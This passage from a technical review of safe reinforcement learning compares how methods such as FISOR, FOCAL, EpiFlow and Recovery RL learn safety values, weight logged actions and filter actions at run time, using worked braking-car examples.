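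The method handles only safety, not reward, and it assumes deterministic dynamics. Proving convergence for the practical version remains open, according to So and colleagues. To serve RCRL, the method would have to supply the starting states while another algorithm handles the reward. The combination looks promising because exploratory starts that turn out to be infeasible would give the agent the practice it needs in limiting the damage.

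### Several good actions and no multiplier

Most online methods are still limited by their policy network, which outputs a single action or a bell curve around one. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering hard left or hard right may be safe, but averaging them would cause a collision. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the bell curve with a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps and can represent both turns.

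To train it, the method defines the distribution of actions that the policy should have. Its density is proportional to

$$\begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha_r Q_r(s,a)\big)\ \text{ for actions with } Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0, & \text{if } s \text{ is feasible,}\\[2pt] \exp\big(-\beta\, Q_h^*(s,a)\big), & \text{if } s \text{ is infeasible.}\end{cases}$$

In a feasible state, actions that would leave the feasible set get probability zero, and the probability of each remaining action increases with its expected return. The constants $\alpha_r$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the policy concentrates on the best actions. The diffusion policy learns the gradient of the logarithm of this action density, which points toward more probable actions. The gradient is $\alpha_r\nabla_a Q_r$ inside the feasible action set and $-\beta\nabla_a Q_h^*$ in an infeasible state, so it can be computed from the two critics.

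This method has no multiplier, so there is no cap to set. In the infeasible state with actions A and B, the returns of 60 and 10 don't affect the policy, and B is $e^{0.2\beta}$ times as likely as A. With $\beta=10$ and only these two actions, the policy would still choose A 12 percent of the time, and with $\beta=50$ almost never. The designer still has to choose $\beta$, but it controls how consistently the agent picks the safer action, not how much risk the agent accepts for more reward.

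Because the method switches abruptly between objectives, it depends on the safety critic being accurate near the boundary between feasible and infeasible states. If the critic gives an infeasible state a value on the wrong side of zero, the policy pursues reward there, with no penalty to offset the error. The paper therefore tests safety experimentally and doesn't claim a guarantee for the learned policy.

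On two quadrotor tasks and a simulated F-16, the method had the best or nearly the best task performance, and it rarely rated unsafe situations as safe. A multiplier-based method behaved less safely, and other reachability methods were more cautious. On two speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the method had the lowest cost of all methods, with competitive reward. In another task, a drone had to pass a group of obstacles to reach its goal. From almost the same starting point, the trained policy sometimes flew around them on the left and sometimes on the right.

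## Training from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct its errors by trying actions and seeing the results, and if its value networks and policy train together, an error in one can spread to the others. Zheng and colleagues therefore avoid training them together in FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), which estimates the safety value from the dataset, estimates the reward value separately, and then fits a policy to the logged actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The policy never influences either estimate, whereas RCRL trains its critics, policy and multiplier in one loop.

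### A near-minimum over logged actions

The safety Bellman equation contains the lowest $Q_h$ among the actions available at the next state. A search over all actions would favor those whose danger the network underestimates, so FISOR considers only logged actions. It can't simply pick the lowest logged value at each state, because with continuous positions and speeds hardly any state occurs twice in a dataset. Instead, it fits $V_h(s)$ to the logged values by *reversed expectile regression*, which uses the loss

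$$L(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb 1\{u>0\}\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s).$$

At $\tau=0.5$ this is ordinary regression, and $V_h$ becomes the average of the logged values. At FISOR's setting of $\tau=0.9$, actions with $Q_h$ below $V_h$ get a weight of 0.9 and those with $Q_h$ above it get 0.1, so low values count nine times as much. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the minimum over the logged actions. The regression is called "reversed" because implicit Q-learning, an earlier offline method, uses the opposite weights to estimate the near-maximum of the reward value. The network for $Q_h$ then trains on the discounted safety update, with $V_h(s')$ in place of the minimum.

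For the car 30 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, full braking has a safety action value of $-5$ and coasting for half a second has $+5$. If half of the recorded drivers braked and half coasted, the average is 0, but the expectile is $0.9\cdot(-5)+0.1\cdot 5=-4$, close to the true minimum. If only one driver in ten braked, the two values get equal weight and the estimate is exactly 0. If even fewer braked, the estimate would be positive and FISOR would classify this feasible state as infeasible.

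On the benchmark the requirement is much stricter. Its datasets record only a cost, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to $-1$ in safe states and to 25 in violating ones. This scale also determines how far ahead a violation can make the discounted value positive. With these settings, braking has a value of $-1$, and coasting, which leads to a crash four steps later, has a value of about 24. If half of the drivers brake, the estimate is $0.9\cdot(-1)+0.1\cdot 24=+1.5$, so the state counts as infeasible. More than about 73 percent of the drivers would have to brake for it to count as feasible. The overestimate also raises the values of earlier states, whose targets include it. This probably accounts for much of the conservatism that Wang and Zhang measured in FISOR's safety value on the Dubins car.

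Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 would lower the requirement from 73 to about 20 percent, but it would also give more influence to any single action whose danger is underestimated. In their navigation example, where half of the data came from a trained safe policy and half from a random one, Zheng and colleagues found that lowering $\tau$ shrinks the learned feasible set. They consider this acceptable because a set that is too small makes the policy cautious rather than dangerous. They chose the value 25 to keep the average predicted safety value near zero, which they could check without running the policy. As a further precaution, they train two networks for $Q_h$ and use the higher estimate.

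Another experiment tested whether the safety value is needed by using the cost value $V_c$ instead to find the feasible set. The return fell on all eight simulated robot tasks. In a task where a car has to drive fast within limits, for example, the normalized return fell from 0.73 to $-0.33$, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. Since $V_c$ is never negative, small errors are enough to make safe states look infeasible.

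*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) generates unlogged actions and trains its critics to rate them poorly, whereas FISOR avoids evaluating its critics on such actions. The generator is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses a logged action into a short random code and the other turns a code and a state back into an action. New codes and small perturbations produce new actions. A classifier picks out those that look unsafe or unlike the data, and training lowers their estimated reward and raises their estimated cost. If the records of a car at 20 meters contain only braking, a sharp turn there would get a high estimated cost, while an ordinary critic's estimate would be a guess. The drawback is that the turn gets a high cost even if it would have saved the car.

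Tao and colleagues take the classifier's labels directly from the recorded trajectories. The label of a step is the largest discounted cost over the following $H$ steps, so no network error can enter it. But it reflects what the recorded driver did rather than what the best driver could have done. If a driver at 60 meters coasts until the crash, the first half second of coasting gets a high-cost label, although the car could still have stopped easily. Unlike reversed expectile regression, this labeling makes no attempt to correct for careless drivers. The method also differs from FISOR in keeping a cost budget with a multiplier and having no separate objective for infeasible states.

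### Weighting the logged actions

FISOR's second task is to learn the reward value. It uses ordinary expectile regression, again with $\tau=0.9$, so that $V_r(s)$ approaches the highest $Q_r$ among the logged actions, and it trains $Q_r$ toward $r+\gamma V_r(s')$. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between its value and the value of its state:

$$A_r(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s),\qquad A_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s).$$

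A high $A_r$ means more reward than usual, and a high $A_h$ means more danger.

In a feasible state, the policy should have the highest expected $A_r$ under two conditions. All of its probability must lie on actions with $Q_h\le 0$, and it must stay close to the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_\beta)$ under $\pi$. With a multiplier $\mu$ on the second condition, the best policy satisfies

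$$A_r(s,a)-\mu\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}=\text{constant}$$

for every allowed action, and solving for $\pi$ gives $\pi\propto\pi_\beta\exp(A_r/\mu)$. The same argument works in infeasible states, with $-A_h$ in place of $A_r$ and no restriction on the actions. With $\alpha=1/\mu$, the result is

$$\pi(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a|s)\cdot\begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb 1\{Q_h(s,a)\le 0\} & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0,\\[2pt] \exp\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

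In principle, $\mu$ would take the value that keeps the policy within a fixed distance of the behavior policy in each state. FISOR instead uses $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_2=5$ in every state, so the distance varies from state to state.

Suppose the behavior policy took three actions equally often in a feasible state. With $\alpha_1=3$, the new policy is as follows.

| Action | $A_r$ | $Q_h$ | Weight | Share |
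|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.4 | $e^{0.6}=1.82$ | 0.71 |
| Third | −0.1 | −0.8 | $e^{-0.3}=0.74$ | 0.29 |

The first action earns the most, and without the safety condition it would get a share of 0.64. The third action has twice the safety margin of the second, but this doesn't increase its share, because any value up to zero satisfies the condition.

In an infeasible state, suppose that three equally common actions have safety advantages of 0.7, 0.2 and 0. With $\alpha_2=5$, their weights are 0.03, 0.37 and 1, so the policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. The actions' returns don't affect these probabilities, but how often each action was logged affects them heavily. If the safest action made up only 1 percent of the records and the other two split the rest evenly, its probability would fall from 0.72 to 0.05, and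 the policy would choose the middle action with probability 0.88. A larger $\alpha_2$ would counteract this but would also magnify errors in $A_h$.

On the benchmark, the infeasible objective also distinguishes between actions less than its formula suggests. Every violation there has the same size, so all policies from an infeasible state have the same worst violation. Only the discount separates them, and it favors the policy whose first violation comes latest. Once the agent is in a violating state, the exact $Q_h$ is 25 for every action, so every advantage is 0, every weight is 1, and the policy should imitate the logged actions. An agent in a hazard will leave it if the recorded agents did, but FISOR gives no extra weight to the actions that lead out.

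Zheng and colleagues fit the policy with a diffusion model. They add random noise to each logged action, train a network to predict the noise, and multiply each squared error by the action's weight. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, removing the noise step by step produces actions from the weighted distribution. This method doesn't require a model of the behavior policy, because the logged actions are already samples from it.

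### What the infeasible objective and the diffusion model contribute

Zheng and colleagues tested both parts by removing them in six tasks where a simulated car must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The table shows the normalized cost, the cost per episode divided by a limit of 10, so values up to 1 count as safe. The last column shows the result of imitating the whole dataset.

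| Task | FISOR | No infeasible objective | No diffusion | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 | 6.19 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 | 4.47 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.97 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 | 1.54 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 | 3.30 |

Without the infeasible objective, the cost rose above the limit in five of the six tasks. It went from 0.26 to 4.61 in CarButton1 and from 0.33 to 5.46 in CarGoal2. This is strong evidence that an offline policy needs to learn about infeasible states. Even a policy that stays safe when it starts in a feasible state can end up in an infeasible one, either because its critics make an error or because the episode starts there.

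The test doesn't show that the policy needs this particular objective, though. Zheng and colleagues removed the objective by setting all weights in infeasible states to zero, so the policy got no training there and its actions were whatever the network happened to produce. That would explain why this version did worse than imitation in three of the six tasks. A fairer test would set those weights to 1, so that the policy imitates the data in infeasible states. In violating states, exact critics would give weights of 1 anyway, so part of the benefit may come from imitation.

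The version without diffusion modeled the policy as a bell curve around a single action. It stayed within the cost limit only in CarButton1, and in the two box-pushing tasks its cost was higher than that of the version without the infeasible objective. Zheng and colleagues explain that a bell curve fits the data poorly both inside and outside the feasible set. A policy that must switch abruptly between two kinds of behavior at the boundary is probably hard to represent this way. FISOR's good results therefore depend on both the policy model and the objective.

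### A reward that the agent can't safely collect

Zheng and colleagues justify the separate training with a three-part lemma. They claim that a policy which picks only actions with $Q_h^*\le 0$ never violates the constraint when it starts from a feasible state. This is true if nothing is random, because every such action leads to another feasible state. They also claim that picking the action with the lowest $A_h^*$ minimizes the worst violation, which is true because the safest policy picks such an action at every step. The remaining claim, about the reward, does not hold.

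It says that a policy which maximizes the expected $A_r^*$ in each state also maximizes the return. The proof starts from a standard identity,

$$\text{return of }\pi=\text{return of }\pi_r^*+\text{sum of } A_r^*\text{ along the path of }\pi,$$

where $\pi_r^*$ is the policy with the highest return when there is no safety constraint. No action has a positive advantage over this policy. If every action is allowed, the agent can always pick one with an advantage of zero, and the sum is as high as possible. But if the constraint forbids the best action in some states, the agent has to accept a loss there, and whether it reaches those states depends on its earlier choices. An action with the highest advantage now can therefore lead to a large loss later.

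Suppose a robot can safely go left or right. If it goes left, it can collect 100 points only by violating the constraint, or stop safely with no points. If it goes right, it can safely collect 10 points. Without discounting, the unconstrained reward critic gives left the value 100 and right the value 10, so the advantages are 0 and $-90$. FISOR's policy therefore goes left, where the safety condition rules out collecting the 100 points, and the robot gets nothing. The identity gives the same result, since going left adds $0-100$ and going right adds $-90$.

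This can happen even when the dataset contains few violations. With $\tau=0.9$, the reward critic assigns the state on the left a value above 10 if over 1.2 percent of the logged actions there collected the 100 points. Datasets for safe offline learning deliberately include unsafe trajectories, and the trajectories with the highest reward are often unsafe.

This situation can arise in a natural problem like the braking car. Let the reward per second be minus the square of the deceleration, and let the car start 60 meters from the wall at 20 m/s. Without the constraint, never braking has the highest return, so coasting has the highest advantage at every distance. The safety condition allows coasting until the car is 25 meters from the wall and then requires full braking. Stopping then takes 2.5 seconds at 8 m/s², for a total penalty of 160. Braking evenly over the full 60 meters would take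 6 seconds at only 3.3 m/s², for a penalty of about 67. FISOR's target policy is safe, but it brakes as late as possible and incurs more than twice the penalty of even braking.

In both examples the error lowers reward but not safety. Of FISOR's two claims, zero violations and the highest possible return, only the first therefore holds, and it requires exact safety values. How much return FISOR loses in practice depends on how often the most rewarding trajectories are unsafe. Separate training also has advantages, since it is stable and one can leave out a part. Zheng and colleagues adapted the method to data without reward labels, where it learned to imitate the safe part of the expert behavior.

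### A reward critic that knows about the constraint

The obvious fix is to exclude unsafe actions when training the reward critic. *Persistent Safety Set Guided Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Choudhury, Brahmanage, Kumar and Paruchuri, 2026), which Wang and Zhang mention, does this by preventing the critic from bootstrapping through unsafe transitions. *Bootstrapping* means using the estimated value of the next state in the training target for the current one. In the robot example, the value of the state on the left is 0 instead of 100 if it includes only safe actions. The critic then values going left at 0 and going right at 10, so the robot goes right. For the braking car, the value of coasting at 60 meters would include the hard braking that has to follow.

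Two of the four researchers, Brahmanage and Kumar, also start from a precomputed set of safe states and actions in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. They make this set depend on a cost budget and restrict the policy to it, again to keep safety separate from the pursuit of reward.

This repair gives up part of the separation. The reward critic must be trained after the safety critic or updated whenever it changes, and errors in the safety critic now affect the reward critic. If the safety critic wrongly marks the only logged route to a goal as infeasible, the values of all earlier states no longer include the reward beyond it. This could happen fairly often with FISOR, because its estimate of the feasible set is cautious. But the safety critic doesn't depend on the reward critic, so the repair shouldn't cause the instability of methods in which the policy and the critics all influence one another.

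### One value for safety and return

Tayal and colleagues take a more thorough approach in EpiFlow. They argue that methods which learn separate values for safety and reward, and combine them with a switching rule, often sacrifice performance. EpiFlow learns a single function of the state $s$ and a target $z$ for the return. With $-h$ as the safety margin, so that positive values are good, this function is

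$$\hat V(s,z)=\max_\pi\ \min\Big\{\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t-z,\ \ \min_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(-h(s_t)\big)\Big\}.$$

It is at least zero exactly when some policy earns a return of at least $z$ and stays safe forever. The highest such $z$ is the best return the agent can earn safely. In the robot example, a target of 10 is achievable at the start, but a target of 11 is not, because only an unsafe policy can reach it. EpiFlow's exact value therefore doesn't lead the robot to the left.

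After each step, the target changes to what the agent still has to earn, $z'=(z-r)/\gamma$. With a target of 10, a reward of 2 and $\gamma=0.99$, the next target is 8.08. The Bellman equation is

$$\hat V(s,z)=\min\big\{-h(s),\ \gamma\max_a\hat V(s',z')\big\}.$$

Apart from the target, this is the equation for a pure safety value. A network can ignore $z$ completely, learn only whether the state is safe, and satisfy the equation without any error. It would then rate every return as achievable from every feasible state. Tayal and colleagues prevent this with an upper bound that follows from the definition,

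$$\hat V(s,z)\le\min\big\{V_r(s)-z,\ V_s(s)\big\},$$

where $V_r$ is the unconstrained reward value and $V_s$ is the pure safety value. The method learns both separately and adds a penalty whenever $\hat V$ exceeds the bound.

The bound rules out the worst failure, but it can't solve the robot's problem on its own. Since $V_r$ is 100 at the start, the bound also permits a target of 50, which no safe policy can reach. Only the Bellman equation can exclude that target, by passing back the information that the points on the left are out of reach. Tayal and colleagues describe the effect of $z$ in this equation as weak and hard to identify from limited data. EpiFlow therefore has the right objective, but whether a network learns it depends on the part of the training most likely to fail.

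To choose an action, EpiFlow finds the highest target with $\hat V(s,z)\ge 0$ and favors actions with the highest joint value at that target. Because a higher target is never easier to reach, it can search by repeatedly halving an interval. If no target is achievable, it uses the lowest one in the interval and acts to restore safety. An error in the search can again make the policy prefer an unsafe path to a safe one. Suppose the estimated target at the robot's start is 12 instead of 10. The safe path to the right misses it by 2, so its value is $-2$. The path to the left has a violation of size 1 and a value of $-1$, so the robot goes left.

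EpiFlow's policy is adapted from *Flow Q-Learning*, a method for offline learning without safety constraints. A *flow* policy, like a diffusion policy, turns random noise into an action over many small steps. Training such a policy to maximize a value is unstable because the gradient has to pass back through all of the steps. *Flow Q-Learning* instead trains the flow only to imitate the data. It then trains a second network to produce an action in one step, staying close to the flow's actions while maximizing the critic's output.

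*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) applies the same idea to a method closer to FISOR. The method learns a safety value with a Bellman recursion, imitates the data with a flow, and trains a one-step network to choose safe actions with a high return, without generating and rejecting candidates. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the calibration data are exchangeable with the cases the agent meets later, which means roughly that both come from the same source. This assumption is easy to break, because a policy that behaves differently from the recorded one visits different states.

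### Moving the logged actions

FISOR only chooses among logged actions. If the hardest braking on record at some state is 6 m/s², its policy has no reason to brake at 8. Keswani and colleagues proposed a method that can go further. FOCAL (feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning) uses nearly the same critics as FISOR, but its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to reproduce each logged action $a$ with a small improvement. For the reproduced action $\hat a$, the main part of the loss is

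$$\begin{cases}\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{in feasible states,}\\[2pt] \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{in infeasible states.}\end{cases}$$

Each logged step therefore uses the gradient of exactly one critic, and nobody has to weigh reward against safety. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the action ends up:

$$\hat a=a+\tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla_aQ_r(s,\hat a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat a=a-\tfrac{\lambda_h}{2}\nabla_aQ_h(s,\hat a).$$

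If a driver in an infeasible state braked at 6 m/s², each additional m/s² lowers $Q_h$ by 0.5, and $\lambda_h=2$, the policy learns to brake at 6.5 m/s². FOCAL divides both $\lambda$s by the average size of the critic's output, so multiplying all rewards by ten has no effect, whereas in FISOR it would make the exponents in feasible states ten times as large.

The loss for feasible states contains no safety term. Keswani and colleagues argue that the logged action is already safe, and that making it safer would only reduce reward. But the reward gradient can make a safe action unsafe. A car exactly 25 meters from the wall has to brake at the full 8 m/s². If the logged driver did so and the reward favors gentler braking, the policy learns to brake a little less and hits the wall. Keswani and colleagues prove that the safety action value of the new action is at most $\lambda_rL_rL_h/2$, where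 $L_r$ and $L_h$ are the steepest slopes of the two critics. This bound is positive, so it limits the danger without ruling it out, and the method has to filter the policy's actions when it runs.

FOCAL also leaves two kinds of logged steps out of the policy's training. The first is an unsafe action in a feasible state ($V_h\le 0$ and $Q_h>0$), which FISOR also gives zero weight. The second has $V_h>0$ and $Q_h\le 0$. Keswani and colleagues discard these steps because $V_h^*$ is defined as the lowest $Q_h^*$ of any action in the state, so a state with a safe action can't be infeasible.

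This is correct with exact values, but an expectile isn't a minimum. FOCAL also sets $h$ to $-1$ or 25, as in the earlier example, where half of the drivers at 30 meters braked and the estimate of $V_h$ at $\tau=0.9$ was $+1.5$. Braking has $Q_h=-1$, so FOCAL would discard the braking steps and train on the coasting ones, though it would shift the coasting actions toward lower danger. FISOR would also misclassify the state as infeasible, but it would give braking the largest possible weight and coasting almost none. FOCAL may therefore discard correct examples of how to stay safe. It would be useful to know how many steps it drops and how often the action was in fact safe.

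### The case against exponential weights

Keswani and colleagues' main argument for FOCAL concerns errors in the critics. In FISOR's weights, an error in the advantage sits in an exponent. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the weight $\exp(\alpha A)$ is on average too large by the factor

$$e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2/2},$$

and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2}-1}$ times its mean. At $\alpha_1=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the average weight is 5 percent too large and the standard deviation is 31 percent of the mean, which is harmless. At $\sigma=0.5$, the average weight is three times too large, and the standard deviation is nearly three times the mean. At $\sigma=1$, both factors are about 90. A few actions with overestimated advantages can then dominate the training.

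For FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of the policy update is at most proportional to the variance of the critic's error, so doubling the error quadruples the bound. An error that is the same for all actions in a state has no effect, because it doesn't change the gradient.

The theorem compares how the two updates grow with the error, not how large they are. FOCAL's bound contains a factor that becomes very large if the policy's actions vary little around each reproduced action, so the bound may be loose. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the exponential weights have no upper limit, but FISOR caps them at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. The caps keep the weights from exploding but introduce a different error. At $\alpha_2=5$, a weight reaches 150 once the safety advantage is below about $-1$. On a scale where safety values range from $-1$ to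 25, actions that are 2 and 10 points safer than usual would get the same weight.

Keswani and colleagues tested the argument by putting limited exponential weights into FOCAL and changing nothing else. They used two tasks, a four-legged robot with a speed limit and a drone that flies in circles. With the limited weights, the cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while with FOCAL's own loss it stayed below the limit throughout. Each version had three training runs. But FISOR uses the same limited weights with a diffusion policy, and Zheng and colleagues report that its cost was zero on both tasks. The weights therefore seem to be a problem for FOCAL's simpler policy network more than for offline learning in general.

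## Choosing the action at run time

FISOR's policy can take actions that leave the feasible set, although in theory it never should, because such actions have zero weight in training. The critics that set the weights are only estimates, and the diffusion model also produces actions that lie between the logged ones. Zheng and colleagues add that training constrains the policy only in states that the dataset covers, while the agent may visit others at run time. Even a policy with a 1 percent chance per step of leaving the feasible set would do so in 87 percent of 200-step episodes. Many methods therefore check each action before the agent takes it. Using the already trained critics for this check requires only a few more network evaluations per step.

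### Two policies and a switch

An older arrangement uses one policy for reward, another for safety, and a rule that decides at each step which of them acts. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, call them the task policy and the recovery policy. A critic estimates the discounted probability that an action leads to a violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a').$$

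The cost $c$ is 1 in a violating state, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. If the critic's estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}$ for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead and tries to minimize $Q_{\text{risk}}$. The critic first learns from recorded violations that the researchers caused on purpose, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

The task policy has to learn what its proposals lead to. If it proposes coasting and the recovery policy brakes, the training data record the result of braking under "coasting". Without this relabeling, the task policy kept proposing the same unsafe actions, and the agent rarely completed its task.

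Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. The ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot. This ratio magnifies differences when violations are rare. Because it adds 1 to both counts, having 19 violations instead of none divides the ratio by 20, with the same number of successes. In one task, though, where a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling others, the method had both the most successes and the fewest violations. That version planned its recovery with a learned model of the world. A version without such a model did much worse, so the results depend on the recovery policy as well as on the rule for switching to it.

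In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the signal that triggers the switch could also be used to call a human for help. But it suggests that the switch often came too late or that the recovery policy was too weak. Discounting can delay the switch. Suppose $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and the threshold is 0.3. A violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $0.8^k$, which exceeds 0.3 only up to $k=5$. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the braking car would get half a second of warning, or 10 meters at 20 m/s, when it needs 25 meters to stop. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.99$, the warning could come 119 steps ahead.

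*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) bases the switch on a safety value instead. Its method, SAGE, drives a simulated race car from the car's camera image and speed. SAGE learns the safety value with the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues. The safe policy takes over when the value of the proposed action comes within a margin $\epsilon$ of the limit. The critic evaluates actions under the safe policy, so in principle it doesn't depend on how the other policy drives. A quick check matters because the simulator keeps running while the agent computes.

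SAGE had significantly fewer violations than other constrained methods in Safety Gym and set a new record on the racing benchmark. The safety critic helped most early in training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still fails sometimes.

A switch can also lose reward if the task policy doesn't account for it. In the earlier example of the car 60 meters from the wall, a task policy trained alone would coast until the safe policy had to brake fully, as FISOR's target policy does. The penalty would be more than twice that of braking evenly. The main argument for the single policy of Yu and colleagues is that the same network earns the reward and does the braking, so the return it maximizes already accounts for the reward lost by staying safe. Relabeling gives Recovery RL some of the same benefit, because the task policy's training data includes the interruptions.

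### Picking from sampled actions

The offline methods have one policy, but they don't always execute its first suggestion.

| Method | Actions considered | Normal choice | If none looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 16 | lowest $Q_h$ | lowest $Q_h$ |
| FOCAL | 16 | highest $Q_r$ among those with $Q_h\le 0$ | lowest $Q_h$ |
| Monotone Viability Learning | 1, or 10 if it fails the check | the policy's own action | lowest predicted cost |

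FISOR's rule is the simplest, but in feasible states it works against FISOR's own objective. In the earlier example with three actions, the policy chose the second action with probability 0.71 and the third with probability 0.29. Both were safe, and the second earned more reward. But the third has the lower $Q_h$, so FISOR takes it whenever it appears among the 16 samples, which happens 99.6 percent of the time. The run-time rule gives up reward for extra safety that the objective doesn't require. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that sampling more candidates makes the policy more conservative.

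In infeasible states, the rule matches the objective. When the safest action was rare in the data, the trained policy chose it only 5 percent of the time, but with 16 samples FISOR chooses it a little over half the time.

Picking the action with the lowest estimated danger also favors actions whose danger the critic underestimates. If 16 actions are equally dangerous and the critic's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen action looks on average about $1.8\sigma$ safer than it is. The benchmark makes this worse because $h$ is $-1$ in every safe state. Exact critics would give the same value to every action that keeps the agent feasible, so the choice among these actions depends mostly on estimation error.

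FOCAL uses the safety critic only as a filter and chooses by reward among the actions that pass. In the three-action example, it would take the second action. It also adjusts how widely it samples. Its policy decodes random codes into actions, and the codes have the standard deviation

$$\sigma_z(s)=\min\big\{1,\ \max\{0.1,\,-V_h(s)\}\big\}.$$

The scale is 0.6 at $V_h=-0.6$ and 0.1 wherever $V_h$ is $-0.1$ or higher, which includes all infeasible states. Narrow sampling keeps the agent close to the policy's most typical action. The implementation also clips every code to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so the actual spread varies less than the formula suggests, from 0.1 to about 0.43.

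With exact values, the scale would hardly vary, because $h$ is either $-1$ or 25 and so the undiscounted $V_h^*$ is too. The learned value lies in between largely because it is an expectile over good and bad logged actions. When Keswani and colleagues recorded the states their agents visited, the scale was strictly between its two limits in half of the states on a hopping task and 39 percent on a drone task. The scale therefore seems to measure how often recorded behavior led to violations from similar states, which is useful but isn't the distance to the feasibility boundary.

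The adjustment appears to help. On one car task, the normalized cost was 0.80 with the adaptive scale and between 1.36 and 1.63 with three fixed scales, with nearly the same return. On the drone task, a fixed scale of 0.1 had a cost of 1.33, against 0.80 for a fixed scale of 1. Sampling narrowly everywhere was the worst choice there, probably because the filter needs some variety in the samples. The chance that 16 samples include a safe one is 81 percent if one sample in ten is safe, but 28 percent if one in fifty is.

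A filter also depends on the accuracy of its critic. On three tasks, FOCAL's critic rated the chosen action as feasible in 12.5 to 25.7 percent of the steps that preceded a violation. In the remaining steps, it rated all 16 candidates as infeasible, so most violations followed an alarm, as in Recovery RL. Keswani and colleagues label a step unsafe if any violation comes later in the episode, so some of these actions may have been harmless and the violation caused by a later mistake. The filter also raised false alarms on these tasks. In 22 to 32 percent of the safe steps, no candidate passed, and the agent ignored reward unnecessarily.

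Monotone Viability Learning intervenes less often. Two networks each estimate the probability that an action leads, without a violation, to a state in the estimated feasible set. If the lower estimate is at least 0.99, the agent takes the policy's own action. Otherwise it compares that action with nine slightly altered versions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Read as a probability, a score of 0.99 still allows a 1 percent risk of failure per step, and at that rate most long episodes fail. The fallback's cost critic predicts cost as if the agent will behave like the average recorded driver after the first action, so it can overestimate the cost of an action that needs skillful braking afterward.

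Wang and Zhang compared this rule with two simpler ones on eight simulated robot tasks. Always taking the policy's own action earned the most reward, but the cost came close to the limit. Always taking the action with the lowest predicted cost gave a much lower return and, surprisingly, a higher cost than the full method. A critic that can detect danger may still be unreliable for choosing actions in states where the policy's own action was fine. The result is some evidence against rules like FISOR's that minimize danger at every step, although the two methods use different critics.

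### Flipping at the boundary

A hard switch at $V_h=0$ is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the car coasts when its estimated $V_h$ is at most zero and brakes fully otherwise, choosing again every 0.02 seconds. It is driving at 20 m/s and is 25.3 meters from the wall, so the true $V_h$ is $-0.3$ and it can still stop. The estimate alternates between 0.4 meters too high and 0.4 meters too low, an error of less than 2 percent of the stopping distance.

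| Step | True $V_h$ | Estimate | Action | True $V_h$ afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.10 | brake | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.70 | coast | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.50 | brake | +0.10 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.30 | coast | +0.49 |
| 5 | +0.49 | +0.89 | brake | +0.49 |
| 6 | +0.49 | +0.09 | brake | +0.49 |

The car switches between coasting and braking, and when it finally brakes continuously, it is too late to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The errors average zero, but their effects don't cancel, because each mistaken step of coasting uses up 0.4 meters of the car's reserve distance, and full braking can only preserve what is left.

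A safety margin fixes this if it covers the largest error in the estimate plus the most that one wrong step can add to the true value. For example, if the car may coast only when the estimate is at most $-0.8$, the true value is at most $-0.4$, and one step of coasting raises it to zero at worst. The car may still switch back and forth between coasting and braking, but it stops in time. A margin can also offset the effect of discounting, which at this speed put the learned boundary about 2.1 meters too close to the wall.

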